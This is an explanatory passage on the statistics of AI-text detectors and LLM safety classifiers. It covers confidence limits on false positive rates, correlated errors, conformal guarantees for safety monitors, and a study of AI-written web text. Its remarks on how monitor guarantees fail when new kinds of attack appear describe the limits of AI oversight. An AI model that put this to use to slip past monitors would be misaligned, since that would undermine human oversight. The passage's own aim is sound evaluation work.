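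An operator can still use the ranking to decide which verdicts to accept. Qwen3Guard was wrong on about a third of inputs, but the error rate fell to 10% when Faulkner and colleagues kept only the 36% of its verdicts that one predictor rated most likely to be right. The other verdicts could go to a stronger model. However, finding this cutoff required the correct labels, so an operator without them would not know where to set it for a 10% error rate. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend CorrectGuard for deciding which verdicts need another check, and advise against using its probabilities to estimate a guard model's overall accuracy.

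## Estimating error rates and base rates when the truth is unknown

Nobody knows a detector's error rates exactly, but a test on labelled texts can estimate them. For a rare error, the estimate can be far too low, for example when none occur in the test.

### How many texts a claim needs

If a detector has an FPR of f and errs independently on each text, the probability that it flags none of n human texts is (1 − f)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for f gives the highest FPR that is still compatible with a clean test at the 95% confidence level. It is close to

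3 / n

If a detector flags none of n human passages, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate (FPR) is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, so its FPR on such passages could be as high as 3/495, or about 0.6%.

| FPR | Human texts needed to support it, if none are flagged | Human texts needed to expect 30 false flags |
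|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

To support a claimed FPR of 1 in 10,000, a vendor must run the detector on about 30,000 human-written texts without a false flag. One false flag raises the requirement to about 47,000 texts, and two raise it to 63,000. A detector whose FPR is exactly 1 in 10,000 will probably fail the 30,000-text test, because it has only a 5% chance of producing no false flags. A detector with an FPR of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance of passing.

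A test with no false positives gives only an upper bound on the false positive rate (FPR), so estimating the rate itself requires a test that produces some. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) recommends following a rule from speaker recognition that requires at least 30 errors of each kind. With 30 false positives, the 95% confidence interval runs from about two thirds of the measured rate to 1.4 times that rate. When a 2010 evaluation of speaker recognisers produced too few false positives, the researchers created more trials by pairing recordings of different speakers. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of speakers, but essays can't be paired to create more trials for a detector.

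Several texts by one author count for less than the same number by different authors, because false flags cluster on particular writers. If a detector always treated the five passages by each of Epoch AI's 99 authors alike, the test would contain only 99 independent results, and the ceiling would rise from 0.6% to 3%. In general, with m texts per author and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same author's texts, n texts are worth about

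n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, the 495 passages are worth about 248, and the ceiling is 1.2%. The vendor in the table would need 60,000 texts instead of 30,000 if it collected five from each author.

### When the error rate itself is in doubt

A confidence limit allows for bad luck in choosing the test texts. It doesn't allow for the possibility that they are the wrong kind of text. Suppose a university is 95% sure that a detector's FPR on its essays is 0.1%, but sees a 5% chance that its students' writing confuses the detector and the FPR is 20%. The probability that the detector flags a given human essay is then

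0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%

If a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays, raising its false positive rate from 0.1% to about 1.1% lowers the likelihood ratio of a flag from 900 to about 82. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, the share of flagged essays that are AI-written then falls from 90% to 45%.

Nearly all of the 1.1% comes from the unlikely case that the FPR is 20%, so even if the 0.1% in the vendor's own test fell to zero, the LR would rise only to 90. A small local test would help much more. If the FPR were 20%, the detector would have about a 0.1% chance of flagging none of 30 independent human-written essays from the university. If it flagged none, the university could almost rule out a 20% FPR, and the LR would return to nearly 890.

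Uncertainty about the FPR also weakens the evidence from repeated flags. Suppose the detector flags two essays by one student, and either both are human-written or both are AI-written. If its errors on the two essays are independent given the FPR, the combined LR is about 405. Squaring the single-flag LR of 82 would give more than 6,700, but this overstates the evidence because a detector that wrongly flags a student's first essay will often wrongly flag the second for the same reason.

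Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, analyse a simpler version of this problem. Their instrument has a probability r of being fully reliable, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. If the report is about the hypothesis itself, the LR of a positive report is

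1 + r / [(1 − r) × a]

If an instrument has a 95% chance of working (r) and a 20% chance of giving a positive result when it doesn't work (a), the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 96. The evidence is limited because we are unsure that the instrument works, even though it never errs when it does.

Bovens and Hartmann ask whether a second positive report is stronger evidence when it comes from the same instrument or from an independent one of equal quality. They prove that the independent instrument is better when (1 − a) × (1 − r) is below one half. This is true in the example above, where two positive reports have an LR of about 9,200 from two instruments and 476 from one. But if r and a are both 20%, the single instrument is slightly better, with an LR of 7.3 against 5.1. A randomizer that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so a second positive report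 is evidence that the instrument works.

That comparison assumes that a randomizer makes a new random draw each time. Most detectors return the same score for the same essay, so a second run adds no evidence. Checking several essays by one student is closer to another of Bovens and Hartmann's cases, in which one instrument tests several consequences of a hypothesis. In that case, a second positive report can even lower the probability of the hypothesis.

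Suppose AI writes half of habitual AI users' essays and 5% of other students' essays. A teacher thinks a detector has a 30% chance of being perfectly reliable, and that an unreliable one would flag 90% of all essays, regardless of who wrote them. If the teacher starts out 50% sure that a student is a habitual user, one flagged essay raises this to 54.7%, but a second lowers it to 53.1%. The second flag mostly suggests that the detector flags everyone, as GLTR did on Park and colleagues' manuscripts.

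Real detectors usually work on some kinds of text and fail on others, and are rarely either perfect or random. The university's two possible FPRs therefore describe a detector better than a single probability that it is reliable.

### Where known negatives come from

To measure an FPR, a tester needs inputs known to lack the target property. For AI-text detectors, a text's date can establish this. The studies of admissions essays and of non-native speakers' manuscripts both used writing from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses web pages from before 2022. Earlier models such as GPT-2 wrote a little of the text on those pages. The method counts correct flags on this AI-written text as false positives, so it slightly overstates the FPR.

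Old text has two other weaknesses. A detector may have been trained on it, which would make the measured FPR too low. Human writing may also have changed since, for instance because people have picked up habits from chatbots. Recording people as they write, as Dycke and colleagues did, avoids both problems but is slow, and their collection has fewer than 100 texts written without AI.

A date can't show that a request to an AI system is harmless. Companies instead rely on the fact that violations are rare in ordinary traffic. The share of traffic that a classifier flags is

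flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

When the base rate is tiny, the FPR can be at most slightly higher than the flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for their new system in a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which a system's verdicts don't affect users. The previous system had refused 0.38% of traffic. If at most 1 request in 10,000 is a real violation, correct flags make up at most 0.01% of traffic, and so at most a fifth of the new system's flags. False alarms would then have fallen from at least 0.37% of traffic to at most 0.05%, assuming that the traffic was similar.

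Live traffic has the right mix of inputs, and there is so much of it that chance variation hardly matters.

### Why the true positive rate is harder to learn

A text's date can't prove that AI wrote it, and people who break a rule usually hide that they did. Researchers therefore have to produce their own positive examples, which may differ from what students or attackers produce.

Test results depend heavily on the examples used. Visokay and colleagues found that an open version of Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of English texts with AI involvement, depending on the collection, while Binoculars caught between 36% and 73%. Leaving out one collection that overlapped with the open Pangram model's training data lowered that model's overall true positive rate on fully AI-generated English text from 90% to 73%.

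In other languages, the open model caught only 36% of AI texts. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same texts, so many of them were detectable. But the texts came from language models from around 2023, and the collection had no French, Spanish or Japanese, so the TPR on current web pages in those languages could be quite different.

A company can check its classifier's flags by hand, but to find misses, reviewers have to read inputs that the classifier passed. If 1 in 10,000 of these is harmful, they would need to read about 300,000 to find 30 misses.

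### What a guarantee on false alarms assumes

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee that the FPR won't exceed a chosen limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe how this works for a monitor that raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a threshold. The developer collects examples with known labels and measures how many safe ones would set off an alarm at each threshold. With n safe examples and a limit of ε, the developer picks the most sensitive threshold for which

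(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Even with no false alarms, this requires at least 99 safe examples for a limit of 1% and 9,999 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. These numbers are about a third of those from the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over the sets of examples the developer might have collected. With 99 examples and a limit of 1%, the developer's threshold has about a 37% chance of having an FPR above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter method that keeps the FPR within the limit for, say, 95% of possible sets, but it requires more examples or a less sensitive monitor.

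Both methods assume that the labelled examples and the later inputs are exchangeable, which roughly means they could have come from the same population in any order. New users, new topics or a new kind of attack can break this assumption, and neither method detects when this happens.

In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI-text detection. They collected more than 370,000 human texts from before November 2022 in eight genres. Their detector compares a new text's score with those of human texts in the same genre and flags the new text only if few of the human texts score higher. If the user doesn't choose a genre, the detector flags the text only if this is true in all eight.

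With the limit set to 1%, the measured false positive rate ranged from 0% for academic writing, finance and user reviews to 2.7% for news. The published rates are consistent with a test of 150 texts per genre. If that was the sample size, news had four false flags when 1.5 were expected, and one such result among eight genres could easily be chance.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 2,000 human texts from RAID, which they had not used to set thresholds and which their guarantee did not cover. The FPR was 0.7% at a limit of 1%, 5.0% at a limit of 5%, and 12.7% at a limit of 10%. They call the last result a slight inflation, but it is 54 more false flags than the limit allows, far too many to be chance.

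A limit on the FPR also does not determine the TPR. At the 1% limit, Zhou and colleagues' detector caught between 83% and 99% of AI texts in their own genres but only 45% of GPT-4's texts in RAID. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors that flag wrong solutions to maths problems. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors that used scores from a separate checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those that used the solving model's own word probabilities caught about half.

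A developer can instead guarantee a limit on misses, but this requires labelled examples of the unsafe behaviour and may cause frequent false alarms.

### Estimating the base rate from flags

The formula for the flag rate has four quantities, so anyone who knows the other three can solve it for the base rate:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It does not require the verdict on any particular text to be correct.

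Suppose a university runs a detector with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 2% on 10,000 essays, and it flags 1,560 of them. The estimated base rate is (15.6% − 2%) / (70% − 2%), or 20%. The flag rate of 15.6% underestimates the base rate because the detector misses 600 AI-written essays and falsely flags only 160 human ones. By the same estimate, 1,400 of the 1,560 flags are correct, so the PPV is about 90%.

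The estimate becomes unreliable when the flag rate is close to the FPR. The table shows how the estimate changes if the true FPR is slightly different from 2%.

| Flag rate | Base rate if FPR is 1.5% | If FPR is 2% | If FPR is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% | below zero |

With a flag rate of 2.5%, an error of one percentage point in the FPR is larger than the quantity the university is trying to measure. A negative estimate means that the assumed FPR is too high for these essays or that chance produced unusually few flags. Testing more essays would not help, because the uncertainty is about the FPR.

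When flags are common, the TPR matters more. A flag rate of 15.6% would imply a base rate of 23% if the TPR were 60% instead of 70%, and 17% if it were 80%. A user who knows only the FPR can calculate a minimum base rate by assuming a TPR of 100%, which here gives 14%.

### AI text on five million web pages

In October 2026, Visokay and colleagues published a study that applied this correction to 5,118,347 web pages, each with at least 500 characters of text. The pages came from 71 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a public archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. Within each snapshot, the researchers grouped websites into six tiers by how well other sites link to them, sampled from each tier, and weighted the results to represent all eligible pages.

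The study ran open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages that contained English. Open Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples, while Binoculars measures how predictable a text is, so one might expect them to make different mistakes. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 served as controls, since nearly every flag on them is false.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram's FPR | Binoculars' FPR |
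|---|---|---|
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English only, .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The researchers had set both thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1% on labelled human text. On bilingual web pages, open Pangram's false positive rate was more than 28 times that. If it catches 73% of AI text on both kinds of page, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16 on an English-only page but only 2.5 on a bilingual one. False flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests the detector was reacting to page templates.

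The flagged pages could in principle have been early AI text. To check, the researchers ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the control pages, 1,593 of which the open model had flagged. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, neither among the 1,593, so the open model's flags were almost certainly errors.

A statistical model then estimated the share of AI text and the detectors' error rates together. It allowed the FPR to vary with a page's language, length, type of site and tier, and the error rates to change once after 2021. By this estimate, 23.6% of eligible pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. From January 2025 to August 2026, the overall share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year,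 up from 4.6 over the previous two years.

The interval is narrow because it takes the model's assumptions for granted. The researchers also tried other assumptions.

| Assumption | Estimate for August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Error rates change once after 2021 (main result) | 23.6% |
| The same, with other settings | 22.3–24.2% |
| Error rates never change | 27.7% |
| The share of AI text never changes | 5.2% |
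| Error rates keep changing (small pilot) | 9–22% |

The versions in which the error rates or the share of AI text never change fit the data much worse than the main version, which is a good reason to reject them. But the pilot fit about as well as a version with a single change. A rising flag rate can come from more AI text or from a rising false positive rate, and the flags alone can't separate the two. Human-written pages from 2026 could separate them, but nobody has a large collection of recent web pages that are certainly human-written.

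Binoculars, the second detector, provides less of a check than it seems to. It caught between 34% and 73% of AI texts in labelled collections, but in the latest snapshots it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged. If its rates on the labelled texts held on the web, the prevalence correction would imply that only 7% to 32% of open Pangram's flags were correct. Under the researchers' model, Binoculars instead catches very little AI text on web pages. This is plausible, since the labelled texts differ from web pages, but it means that the estimate depends mostly on one detector. The researchers ran Pangram 4 only on control pages and labelled texts, so running it on a sample of recent pages would be a valuable check.

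About 24% is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it is more uncertain than its interval suggests. The estimate for pages without English is even weaker, because it relies on open Pangram alone and ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across the versions that let error rates change once.

### When evidence from two detectors can be multiplied

Multiplying two detectors' LRs, as in the earlier example of detectors A and B, requires their verdicts to be independent among human texts and among AI texts. Visokay and colleagues tested each condition separately.

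Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million control pages with English. Independent errors would have produced 5,422 shared flags, so the detectors' false positives were nearly independent. Among 2,891 AI texts from RAID, both flagged 1,670, compared with 1,512 expected under independence, and the correlation between their verdicts was 0.27. Each detector was more likely to miss an AI text if the other had missed it.

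Combining these counts shows how much the correlation matters. The table assumes that RAID's AI texts are like those on the web, which they may not be.

| Verdicts | LRs multiplied | LR from shared counts |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 171 | 194 |
| Only Binoculars flags | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Only open Pangram flags | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Neither flags | 1/11 | 1/7 |

In this example, multiplying is safe when both detectors flag a page, because it slightly understates the evidence. It overstates the evidence when neither detector flags the page. If a quarter of pages contain AI text, a page that neither detector flags has a 4.8% chance of containing some, but multiplying would give 2.8%.

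Detectors from the same developer are a worse pair to combine. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the RAID texts that open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that open Pangram caught. Its overall miss rate was about 13%, so if neither detector flagged a text, multiplying their likelihood ratios would treat the second result as nearly three times as strong as it is. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their model for this reason.

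Detectors that err independently on one population also won't necessarily do so on another. If the seven detectors in Liang and colleagues' study had erred independently, all seven would have falsely flagged at most about three of the 91 TOEFL essays, but they all flagged 18. For a student who wrote one of those 18, seven flags could have been little better evidence of AI use than one.

A university with its own labelled essays doesn't need to assume independence. It can calculate the LR for each combination of verdicts directly. Sample size is again a problem, because two good detectors will rarely flag the same human essay. Visokay and colleagues could count 5,278 shared false flags only because they had 1.77 million pages, and a university with 300 human essays would probably find none.
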